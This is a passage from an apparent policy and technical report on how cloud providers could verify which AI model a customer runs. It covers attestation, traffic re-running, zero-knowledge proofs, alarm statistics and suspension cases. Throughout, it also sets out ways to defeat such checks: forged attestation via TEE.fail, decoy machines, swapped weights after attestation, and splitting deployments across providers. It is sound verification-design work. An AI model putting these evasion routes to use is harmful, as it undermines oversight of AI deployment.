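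Running the scanner only during inspections greatly reduces the time during which an intruder can use it. Suppose a provider has 500 large customers and inspects ten of them a year for one day each. The scanner would have access for 10 customer-days a year, compared with 182,500 if it ran all the time. The benefit depends on the scanner being unavailable on the other days. If one administrator can switch it on with a command, an intruder with that administrator's account can do the same.

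Someone could also forge the trigger for an inspection. An intruder who already controlled the scanner might send a false complaint about a competitor, or distort the competitor's usage data, to get the provider to open access to the competitor's machines. Requiring independent evidence before each inspection would make this harder.

Running the scanner only after a trigger also limits what inspection can find. The provider cannot tell models with the same architecture apart from usage data. If a customer declared a licensed model but ran an unlicensed one with the same architecture, the provider would have no reason to scan unless someone reported the customer.

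## Proof of the model's identity from the customer's hardware

A customer can prove to its cloud provider which model it is running without revealing the weights, prompts or answers. Confidential computing, which stops the provider from reading a rented machine's memory, also lets the hardware sign a statement about what the machine has loaded. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the provider can look up the hash in a registry. This works well for customers who run a registered model unchanged, but less well for those with modified models or private serving software. It also depends on the customer's cooperation, because a customer can decline to send the statement.

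### How the hardware keeps the provider out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the chip seals off from all other software, including the owner's. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, so someone with root access to the host sees only encrypted data.

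*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that Nvidia's similar mode for accelerators also encrypts traffic between them, disables detailed profiling and restricts fine-grained timers. The provider loses some telemetry but keeps its power meters and network counters, and it can still switch the machine off.

With encryption alone, the customer could not tell whether the protection was on or whether somebody had altered the software. The processor therefore hashes the software as the machine starts and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker has certified. Anyone with the maker's public certificates can check this signed report, called an attestation.

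Chip makers designed attestation mainly so that customers could trust machines they did not own. A licence check reverses the roles, because the provider has to be convinced and the customer, who might want to cheat, chooses the software.

### One exchange from start-up to approval

No single product does all of this for licences, but published systems cover most of the steps. The nearest is a prototype that Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. Adapted to a licence check, an exchange could run as follows:

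1. The verifier, which could be the provider or an independent body, sends the machine a fresh random number. The signed report has to include this number, so the customer cannot reuse an old report.
2. The provider's host starts the protected virtual machine from an agreed software image, and the processor hashes the image.
3. The virtual machine asks the accelerator for its own signed report, which shows that it is genuine and has its protection switched on. The two then set up an encrypted link.
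4. A loader, which is a small program in the image, copies the weights into protected memory and hashes them there.
5. The loader gives the processor a single hash that covers both the weights' hash and the random number. The processor adds this to its report on the image, and a separate protected program signs the whole report.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, the random number and the image, and then looks for the weights' hash in the registry. If the entry is licensed for this customer, the verifier returns its approval and the serving program starts.

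Commercial services can already check the hardware reports. Intel runs one that verifies the processor's report itself and forwards the accelerator's report to Nvidia.

The verifier learns the hash, the software image and the identity of the chip. If the model is public, the verifier can identify it from the hash. If the model is private and not in the registry, the verifier can tell only whether the same model is used again. A customer who doesn't want the provider to know this could use an independent verifier that tells the provider only "approved" or "not approved".

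### Connecting the signature to the weights

Ordinary attestation may not cover the weights. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that the basic report on a protected virtual machine covers only its memory at launch. The machine usually loads the weights later, from a disk or over the network, so the report could be the same whether the machine then serves a licensed model or a stolen one.

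Developers can close this gap in several ways. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose software image contains the expected hashes of the model's files. Its loader checks the downloaded weights against these hashes before the serving program, vLLM, is allowed to load the model. The hash of the image therefore also identifies the model, but every new model needs a new image. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) instead hashes the weights once at start-up and includes the result in every later report, so one image can serve many models.

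Linux can also log the hash of each file that the machine opens, and protect the log with a register that software can add to but not rewrite. The log would show whether the customer opened a second model file, but it would also give the verifier the names of unrelated files.

All these methods depend on an honest loader, because a dishonest one could hash a licensed model and then serve another. If the loader's code is public, reproducible builds let the verifier check it, as they would for a provider's scanner. But many companies keep their serving software secret, in which case the verifier knows only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it.

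Imamura proposes two further certificates to solve this. One protected machine compiles the secret source code and signs a certificate linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. Another runs agreed tests on the same source and signs a certificate linking its hash to the results. The verifier checks that both certificates refer to the same source and build settings, and that the finished program is the one now running. The verifier can then confirm, without seeing the code, that the running program passed the tests.

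The certificates are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Imamura demonstrated the testing step with Bandit, which looks for common security mistakes in Python programs and would be unlikely to detect a loader that gave false information about a model. A developer could also run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the verifier has to choose the tests. It would probably be easier to require a short public loader and stop the customer's secret code from fetching any other weights.

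### Proving where a modified model came from

If a model has been modified, its hash no longer matches, but a protected machine could compare fingerprints instead and sign only the result. Imamura's auditing method would allow this because it can audit weights as well as code.

Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a more exact solution for customers who modify the model inside protected hardware. Their system signs a record containing the hashes of the original model, the settings, any new training data and the finished model. A customer could use this record to show that its model was made from a licensed one by a stated method, without anyone having to interpret a similarity score. Measuring and signing added at most 2.3% to the time taken to fine-tune three models of about 4 to 8 billion weights, and 4.8% to the time taken to compress one of them.

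The record does not help with the many modified models that already exist, since nobody can sign for training that has already happened elsewhere. It also does not establish whether the parent model's licence covers the modified version.

### What stops a different model from loading afterwards

A report describes the machine at one moment. If the customer still had root access inside the virtual machine, it could pass the check with a licensed model and load a different one a minute later. The agreed image therefore has to exclude administrator logins and prevent the customer from starting its own programs. Under this design, neither the customer nor the provider has root access.

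Imamura describes Confidential Containers, a system that can enforce such limits. At launch, the host gives the virtual machine the hash of a policy that lists the permitted software. A program inside the virtual machine checks the policy against this hash and starts only what the policy allows. Since the provider runs the host, it could refuse to start any machine whose image or policy it did not recognise, without reading the customer's memory.

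The loader also has to hash the copy of the weights that the machine will use. If it hashed a file on an ordinary disk and then read the file again to load it, someone could swap the file in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid this by hashing a model only after it is in protected memory.

Adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA produces, need separate treatment because some serving programs can load them while a model is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes an adapter in the hash, but a licence check would also need an image that cannot load new adapters later. Each restart should require a new exchange.

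The customer could also run a licensed model as a decoy on a protected machine that passes every check, and serve the public from an ordinary machine. The provider would therefore need a report from every machine in a large deployment, which is feasible because it knows which machines it has rented out.

### Hardware support and speed in 2026

Customers can already rent suitable hardware. Nvidia has released software for confidential computing on its Hopper accelerators, such as the H100, and on the newer B200, when they are paired with processors that support Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the feature also works on its Rubin chips, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends it to a whole rack. Arm has a similar design for processors, but Sakurai had to test it on an emulator in *TEE Anchor* (2026) because no production hardware was available.

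The slowdown can be much smaller than Jain and colleagues estimated. Asad and Grunseid measured it on one server with eight B200s, running each test with protection on and off.

| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| A 72-billion-weight model on one accelerator, patched software | Usually under 1% |
| A 229-billion-weight model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
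| The same model on eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| An 8-billion-weight model on one accelerator, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10 to 13% |

The high figure for standard software comes mostly from delays in sending instructions and results between the processor and the accelerator. The patches largely remove these delays. The arithmetic hardly slows down. With several accelerators, encrypting the traffic among them adds overhead that software cannot remove entirely.

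Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, though they note that Nvidia has independently reported similarly low figures. They used only one server, so their results do not cover the largest models, which run across several. They also did not measure how long attestation takes or how long a protected machine takes to start.

Loading a model does take longer with protection. In one of their tests, transfers from processor to accelerator fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At the slower speed, each accelerator in the earlier trillion-weight example would take about 36 seconds to receive its 125 gigabytes, compared with 2.4 seconds without protection. The delay would matter little for a service that runs for weeks.

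Hashing the weights also causes delay mainly at start-up, and a service that did it only once, at that point, would have almost no further delay. Chantasantitam and colleagues simulated a session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring and signing took about 29 of the 256 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent hashing the model's 15 gigabytes, and producing the signed reports took less than a second. At the same speed, a 1-terabyte model would take about half an hour to hash on one processor core, or about four minutes if eight cores each hashed a share.

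Some companies already offer protected inference to the public. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, and outsiders can verify it. Since 2024, Apple has used a similar approach to run some of its devices' AI features on servers with its own chips.

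The Azure policy is close to what a licence check needs, but it solves an easier problem. Microsoft runs that service itself, so it already knows which model is loaded and only has to prove this to its users. On a rented machine, the customer would have to prove to Microsoft which model is loaded, using software that both accept.

### Physical attacks and forged reports

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a recent Intel or AMD server extract secrets from its protected memory. Sakurai explains that on Intel machines these secrets can include the key that signs attestation reports, which the attacker could use to forge reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

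Neither processor maker promised a fix. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Sakurai expects a full solution to require changes to the processors' memory encryption, and considers waiting for them unrealistic.

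A cloud customer normally cannot touch the provider's servers, but it could buy a server of its own, extract its chip's signing key and sign a false report that a licensed model was running. The provider can detect this fairly simply, because the maker's certificates tie each signing key to a particular chip and the provider can check whether the chip named in the report is in the machine it rented out.

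An outside regulator has no inventory of a data centre's chips. Sakurai proposes that the data centre's owner sign a certificate for each chip, and finds that checking a certificate adds only about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD offers registered cloud companies signing keys that show which company's machine a report came from.

The certificates help only if the data centre's owner is honest, because a provider could attack its own servers to read a customer's weights and conversations, or to forge an approval for a model it runs itself. Customers therefore have to trust the provider's physical security, and a regulator could not rely on attestation alone to check a provider's own models. Ansari similarly finds no inference-stage control adequate against a highly capable deployer backed by a state.

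Flaws in the chips can also let an attacker forge reports without physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites the ÆPIC Leak, an error in Intel processors that let an attacker extract secrets and forge reports. The survey adds that a manufacturer could secretly help a spy agency produce valid reports for a false machine, and that nothing in the technical design would prevent this. An American regulator might accept that risk with American chip makers, but China would be much less likely to accept it in a treaty with the United States.

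### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Rival states would need a design that did not depend on trusting each other's chips. Naci Cankaya of MIRI's technical governance team proposes one in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026. One of the example rules the design is meant to enforce resembles a licence check, since countries would have to put AI systems on an approved list before deploying them, even internally.

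The design treats the AI servers as a closed box and records what goes in and out. Simple devices called network taps copy all the traffic on the link between a group of servers and the outside world, hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly. Once the verifier has the hashes, the operator cannot change its records unnoticed.

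Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic, the weights and the settings to an isolated room in the same data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters built from different supply chains, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster runs the same prompt through the declared model and compares its answer with the recorded one. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and the operator and the verifier can both see everything that leaves.

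Re-running a prompt with the wrong model should give a different answer, so the test can in principle distinguish a licensed model from a fine-tuned copy even when most fingerprints would match both. Two very similar models may still give the same short answer. For such cases, Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of some of the model's intermediate results.

The comparison works only if the room can reproduce the original rounding errors, so the operator has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across accelerators and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal service. Cankaya has shown exact reproduction for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but the program is a proof of concept that has not been optimised for speed.

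Random sampling keeps the number of checks small, as it does when an inspector checks blocks of weights. If a check always detects an answer from an unapproved model, 300 checks without a failure let the verifier be 95% confident that such answers make up less than about 1% of the total. After 3,000 checks, the limit is about 0.1%. The number of checks needed is the same whether the service answers a million requests a day or a billion.

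A rule-breaker could try to avoid the taps, for example by sending data out through power lines or radio signals. Cankaya proposes limiting this with filters, jamming and guards. Inspectors could also check whether there is room for a hidden second model by filling all spare memory with random data and then testing whether the data is still there. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

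Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya argues that ordinary components would suffice in principle and hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. One part, a fixed-function device for removing hidden messages from network traffic, does not exist yet. The two sides would also need a way to tell cheating from faults, because a stray bit flip could make a comparison fail.

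The design also poses a privacy risk to the public. Conversations stay in the data centre, but a chatbot's operator might have to store them for as long as the verifier could ask for them. The isolated room would hold both weights and conversations, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from it could matter.

In an ordinary cloud, the provider and the customer would split the operator's role. The provider owns the network and could install taps without the customer's help, but the customer usually encrypts its traffic and holds the keys. The provider would therefore have hashes of encrypted data, and would need the customer to supply the decrypted data and the weights. A domestic scheme could probably drop some of the protections against hostile states, such as the third cluster, if both companies accepted the same auditor.

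### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for an isolated room. It is a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. For each licensed model, the registry would hold a commitment, a short code computed from the weights that works much like a hash. The customer would prove that the weights matching that code produce a given answer from a given prompt. The verifier would never handle the weights and would not have to trust the customer's chips.

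Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya bases his estimates on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass involves about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, which an A100 running at half its peak speed would finish in about a third of a second. The proof therefore took more than 2,000 times as long as the pass.

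Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. One A100 could produce about 108 such proofs a day. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 accelerators serving a model of this size. If 100 of them did nothing but produce proofs, and no check failed in a day, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger, with about 1.3 trillion weights, he expects each proof to take ten times as long, or more than two hours. Showing with the same confidence that less than 1% of requests had broken the rules would require 300 proofs, which would occupy about 28 accelerators for a day.

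The estimate for the larger model extrapolates the trend in zkLLM's results far beyond the models it tested. A survey that Cankaya cites suggests that specialised hardware could speed up proofs by a factor of ten to 100. For now, attestation is far faster, since the processor and accelerator in the H100 tests produced their reports in about a second, whatever the size of the model.

Today's proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded decimals, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the customer's service gave. The verifier could accept small differences, or the proof could reproduce the accelerator's rounding, though how to do this remains an unsolved problem. Standard proof systems also require the customer to reveal the model's architecture, which some developers regard as a trade secret.

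A proof does not show that the customer's service gave the answer in question. A customer could keep a licensed model just to produce proofs and serve the public with another. Cankaya avoids this by using proofs only for randomly chosen requests from the recorded traffic, so the network taps and the physical guards would still be needed.

### Trust, leakage and customers who refuse

The designs shift trust from the provider's staff to other people and devices, and each reveals something different.

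| Design | Whom the verifier or customer must trust | What leaks | If the customer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider reads the memory | The provider's staff and scanner | Potentially everything on the machine | Works on ordinary machines that the provider can read; fails on protected ones |
| Hardware signs a hash of the weights | The chip makers, the authors of the loader and those who guard the building | The hash, the software image and the chip's identity | No report |
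| Re-running recorded traffic | Each side's own computers, plus guards and inspectors | The result, and possibly a few bits through deliberate faults | Hashes of the traffic, but no way to read or re-run it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of recorded traffic | The mathematics, the network taps and the guards | Usually the model's architecture | No proof |

Only direct inspection can identify a model against the customer's wishes, and the customer can prevent it by renting a protected machine. The other designs work only if the provider makes them a condition of service, for example by keeping the machines off until a signed report arrives.

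Such a condition would be hard to apply to existing hardware. Nvidia's A100 and older accelerators do not support confidential computing, so their users could not produce a complete report. Google and Amazon would need to add equivalent features to the accelerators they design. The provider would have to exempt machines without these features, use another kind of check, or stop renting them for large deployments.

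## Acting on a finding, and what the scheme would miss

Unlicensed models are probably rare among large deployments, so most alarms from a licence check would be false, and switching off the wrong model could take down a service that many people use. A provider therefore needs to start with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. The check would raise no alarms for models on machines the provider does not own, where many unlicensed models may run.

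### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose providers host 100,000 large deployments, 100 of them unlicensed, and a test classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 unlicensed deployments and 4,995 of the 99,900 lawful ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags would be correct. Providers that cut off every flagged deployment would shut down about 53 lawful ones for every unlicensed one.

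Catching more unlicensed models would hardly change this. Even if the test caught all 100, only 2% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about 100 lawful deployments, and 49% of alarms would be correct. That would justify questioning the customer, but a provider that shut down every flagged deployment would be wrong about half the time.

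Combining tests also helps. Before any test, the odds that a given deployment is unlicensed are 1 to 999. An alarm from the 95% test multiplies the odds by 19, because the test is 19 times as likely to flag an unlicensed model as a lawful one. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality raises the odds to 361 to 999, or a 27% chance that the model is unlicensed. A third such alarm raises the chance to 87%.

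The tests are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A lawful private model missing from the registry could fail several of them for the same reason. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second test, about 2,600 false alarms remain after it, and only 3% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's licence documents, instead of measuring the same weights again.

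Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also recommend combining signals when a provider looks for dangerous misuse. In their example, a warning about the content of requests and a spike in computing use might together justify opening selected logs, unless a verified customer's legitimate work explains both. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they have relevant knowledge and an interest in the answer.

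The figure of 100 unlicensed models is an assumption. If there were 1,000, about 16% of the first test's alarms would be correct. The 5% false alarm rate is not too pessimistic, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a rate of about 3% on the easier task of detecting training. They point out that a regulator would probably choose a sensitive setting and accept more false alarms, while a provider would want to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A licensing law would have to specify who chooses the setting.

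### From an alarm to a decision

O'Brien and colleagues advise AI developers to set a low threshold for mild responses and a high threshold for shutdown, and to decide in advance who can authorise each. The same approach would suit a cloud provider. The table shows one way to apply it to a licence alarm.

| Step | Who should decide | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second check with different evidence | The provider's analysts | Staff time, or a missed model if they dismiss a true alarm |
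| Question to the customer | The provider's compliance staff | An annoyed customer, or a warning to a dishonest one |
| Request for proof | Compliance staff, with an independent verifier if the model is secret | Legal and engineering work for the customer |
| Limits on service | A senior manager, for a fixed period | Slower service and lost business |
| Report to a regulator | The provider's lawyers, using criteria set by law | Exposed trade secrets and a needless investigation |
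| Shutdown | A regulator or court, except in an emergency | An outage for everyone who depends on the model |
| Appeal | A body independent of the provider and the regulator | A longer wrongful outage, or an unlicensed model back in service |

Security teams already sort alarms into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", which are correct detections of something that turns out to be approved. Benign positives would be common in licence checks. Cursor's critics, for example, correctly identified Kimi K2.5 but did not know about the private agreement that allowed Cursor to use it. The provider should therefore start by asking whether the customer has permission, without accusing it of anything.

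Asking also warns a dishonest customer, who could switch models before answering. O'Brien and colleagues mention that cyber defenders sometimes let an intruder carry on while they find out who it is. A provider could at least save its existing usage records before making contact. An abrupt change in the customer's power use or network traffic after that would be a reason to look further, though customers also change models for ordinary reasons.

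A cloud provider has cruder ways to limit a service than a developer does. A developer can cap the number of requests or remove one dangerous feature, while a provider that only rents out machines can refuse to supply more of them or restrict their network traffic. These limits would stop an unlicensed service from growing but let its current users keep their access.

Some industries let many people order a halt. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause it. O'Brien and colleagues also describe how Covid-19 vaccine trials stopped when a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, the board investigated, and regulators reviewed its advice on whether to resume. Letting many people order a pause would suit a model that has not yet gone into service. Once people depend on a model, pausing it does damage, so fewer people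 should be able to do so.

Automatic shutdown makes sense when harm can happen within seconds. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that stops a model from explaining how to design a new pathogen, since the damage is done once the text reaches the user. A missing licence rarely becomes more dangerous from one minute to the next, so a person usually has time to decide whether to shut the model down. If a regulator has already found a particular model dangerous, the provider may have to act at once, but it still needs good evidence that the model on the machine is the one the regulator identified.

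The earlier example gives a rough test of when it is worth shutting down a model after a single alarm. With 53 false alarms for every correct one, stopping an unlicensed model would have to prevent at least 53 times as much harm as stopping a lawful one causes. That might be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is very unlikely to be true of a customer service chatbot whose owner has not renewed its licence.

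### Two wrongful or disputed suspensions

Railway's case shows the harm a mistaken suspension can do. Railway hosts other developers' software and rents part of its capacity from Google. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. According to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*, there was no warning. Railway has more than three million users, who run about ten million services and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026).

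Google restored the account within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, but Railway's services were down for about eight hours (webhosting.today, 2026). Software on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but users could not reach it because Railway's system depended on Google. InfoQ (2026) quotes a business customer that made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, and says that Google had not publicly explained the suspension. Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google, so even a large customer cannot count on a phone call before an automated system suspends its account.

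A fast appeal would therefore not be enough to protect a live service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. In a licence dispute, the fallback would need to be something whose licence nobody questions. A provider could require such a fallback when renting machines to a hospital or an emergency service, and let the customer switch to it before any shutdown.

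Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, raised a different problem. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, and Microsoft stopped serving it. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained of losing access to its own data and to products it had paid for. After the Delhi High Court issued a notice, Microsoft restored the services within two days, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). ThePrint reports that the court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

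In this case, an American provider cut off an Indian customer because of European law, and an Indian court heard the complaint. A licensing scheme could easily produce similar conflicts, since a model might be licensed where its users live but not where the data centre is. The case also suggests that customers should be able to retrieve their data while they appeal, since a provider can stop a model from running without locking its owner out of unrelated files.

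### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

Microsoft has acted against a customer without reading the customer's data. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. On 25 September, the company disabled some of the services it provided to a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

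Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The review used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

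In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an earlier review of its work with the Israeli military, based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The second review began with much more specific allegations, and the records were more useful because Microsoft knew what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

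Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms the findings. It says neither Covington & Burling, the law firm that conducted the review, nor its technical advisers read the ministry's content. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) criticises the review for leaving open what the military stored and how it used it.

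The Microsoft case is encouraging for a provider that wants to act without inspecting memory. Microsoft combined an outside report with its own records, then disabled particular services and kept others running, including its cybersecurity work. But storage records were unusually relevant to this allegation, because millions of recorded calls take up a lot of space. If a whistleblower said that a customer was running a stolen model on 500 accelerators, the provider could use billing records to confirm the number of accelerators, but not which model they were running. To confirm the model, it would still need a copy of the weights, a signed hardware report or an admission.

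The decision may also have had little effect on the surveillance. Public reporting cited in Microsoft's summary suggests the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The Decoder reports that The Guardian's sources named Amazon Web Services as the destination. An operator of an unlicensed model could also switch providers. Providers could warn one another about customers they had cut off, but then no other provider would accept a wrongly accused customer, so such warnings should wait until an appeal is over.

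The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since decided to strengthen its checks on national security work before signing contracts. Asking for a model's licence documents before deployment would likewise avoid some of the harder decisions about live services.

### How much computing capacity the scheme could reach

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s. Chinese companies own just over 5%.

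These figures overstate what a scheme based on cloud providers could check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Meta has no cloud division, and that the other four companies use part of their capacity for their own models and products, such as search and advertising. Epoch AI is unsure how this compares with the amount they rent out. If Meta held 10 of the 71 percentage points, and the other four rented out between a third and two-thirds of their capacity, their customers would be using about 20 to 40% of the world's capacity. Smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, would add to this.

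A large part of the rented capacity serves OpenAI and Anthropic, which governments already know well. The two companies rent nearly all the computing power they use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 2.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. A regulator can ask them directly which models they run. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Far more organisations use the rest, for many other kinds of work, and a regulator could learn something new from a provider's checks there.

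Capacity is also a poor measure of how many unlicensed models a scheme would find. One company running a popular chatbot may use more accelerators than thousands of small deployments, but it is much less likely to hide an unlicensed model.

### What would remain out of reach

The clearest gap is privately owned hardware. Ansari notes that providers' records do not cover machines on a customer's own premises. Microsoft said in its May 2025 statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. A company with enough money could avoid a cloud licence check by buying its own accelerators.

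The scheme could also miss foreign and small providers. An American law would not bind a foreign cloud company with no business in the United States. Epoch AI's figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. That is about half a per cent of the world's capacity, but enough to fill 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each.

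A customer could also spread one service over several providers. Inference is easier to divide than training, because each copy of a model can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others. If checks began at 1,000 accelerators, a service with 3,000 spread evenly over four providers would stay below the threshold at each. Providers could detect this by pooling their customer records, but they would then be sharing commercially sensitive information with competitors.

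Very capable models can run on few accelerators. Once compressed to half a byte per weight, even a trillion-weight model fits on one server with eight H100s. That server could serve a small group of people, though not millions. Smaller models can also make up for some of their weakness by doing more computation for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let Qwen3-4B perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion weights, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

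The checks might lead some operators to move unlicensed models into these gaps. Suppose 200 unlicensed deployments exist worldwide, and 100 of them are on participating clouds, as in the first example. The 95% test would flag 95, just under half of the total. If the operators of 40 of those 100 then moved them elsewhere, the test would flag 57 of the 200. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 1.9% to 1.1%.

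These operators would still have to buy hardware or use a less convenient provider if they moved. The scheme would be most effective against careless customers and those who need a lot of capacity quickly, and least effective against a well-funded state.

### Who pays for checks and mistakes

Staff time would probably cost more than the computing. If each of the 5,090 alarms took four hours to review at $100 an hour, one round of checks would cost about $2 million. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 195 alarms, which would cost about $78,000 to review. This would give providers a financial reason to improve the test, but they could save money just as easily by making it less sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously.

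If only large providers had to run checks, smaller ones could charge less and attract the customers who most wanted to avoid inspection. A levy on all providers in proportion to the accelerators they rent out would prevent this, although providers would probably pass the cost on to customers.

Wrongful shutdowns are harder to compensate. A customer may lose far more business than a refund of its rent would cover, and its own users may have losses too. If providers had to pay for all of this, they would be reluctant to act on any alarm, but if they paid nothing, they would have little reason to avoid mistakes.

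O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers that have to withdraw a model could share the losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipping companies do with large losses, with rules on membership and payments to prevent free-riding. Cloud providers could use a similar fund to compensate customers they had wrongly cut off. Each provider would pay part of every claim against it, so that it still had a reason to be careful. The government should pay when a regulator ordered the shutdown.

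### Providers that judge their rivals

Many of the companies that would run the checks also sell AI models. Google develops Gemini and rents machines to Anthropic, while Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and also host other companies' models. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Google could therefore have to judge models from Anthropic, a competitor, while SpaceX, another competitor, judged Google's.

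A provider might treat an alarm about a rival's model more seriously than it deserved, because even a short outage could send users to the provider's own service. It might also be lenient with a rival that pays it billions of dollars in rent. These two incentives would not reliably cancel out, and a small start-up would not spend enough with the provider to get that leniency.

Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing AI organisations may also favour incumbents over new competitors. This effect would be stronger if the incumbents owned the clouds and decided whether a newcomer's paperwork was good enough.

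The simplest safeguard is to limit the provider's role to gathering evidence. The provider would run a test with a fixed threshold and pass serious cases to an independent body. That body would decide about licences and shutdowns, where possible without seeing the customer's name. Auditors could check for bias by placing models of known status on the cloud under different company names and comparing how the provider treated them.

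Someone other than the provider would need to check the provider's own models. Otherwise, a provider could subject its rivals' models to licence checks that its own never had to pass.
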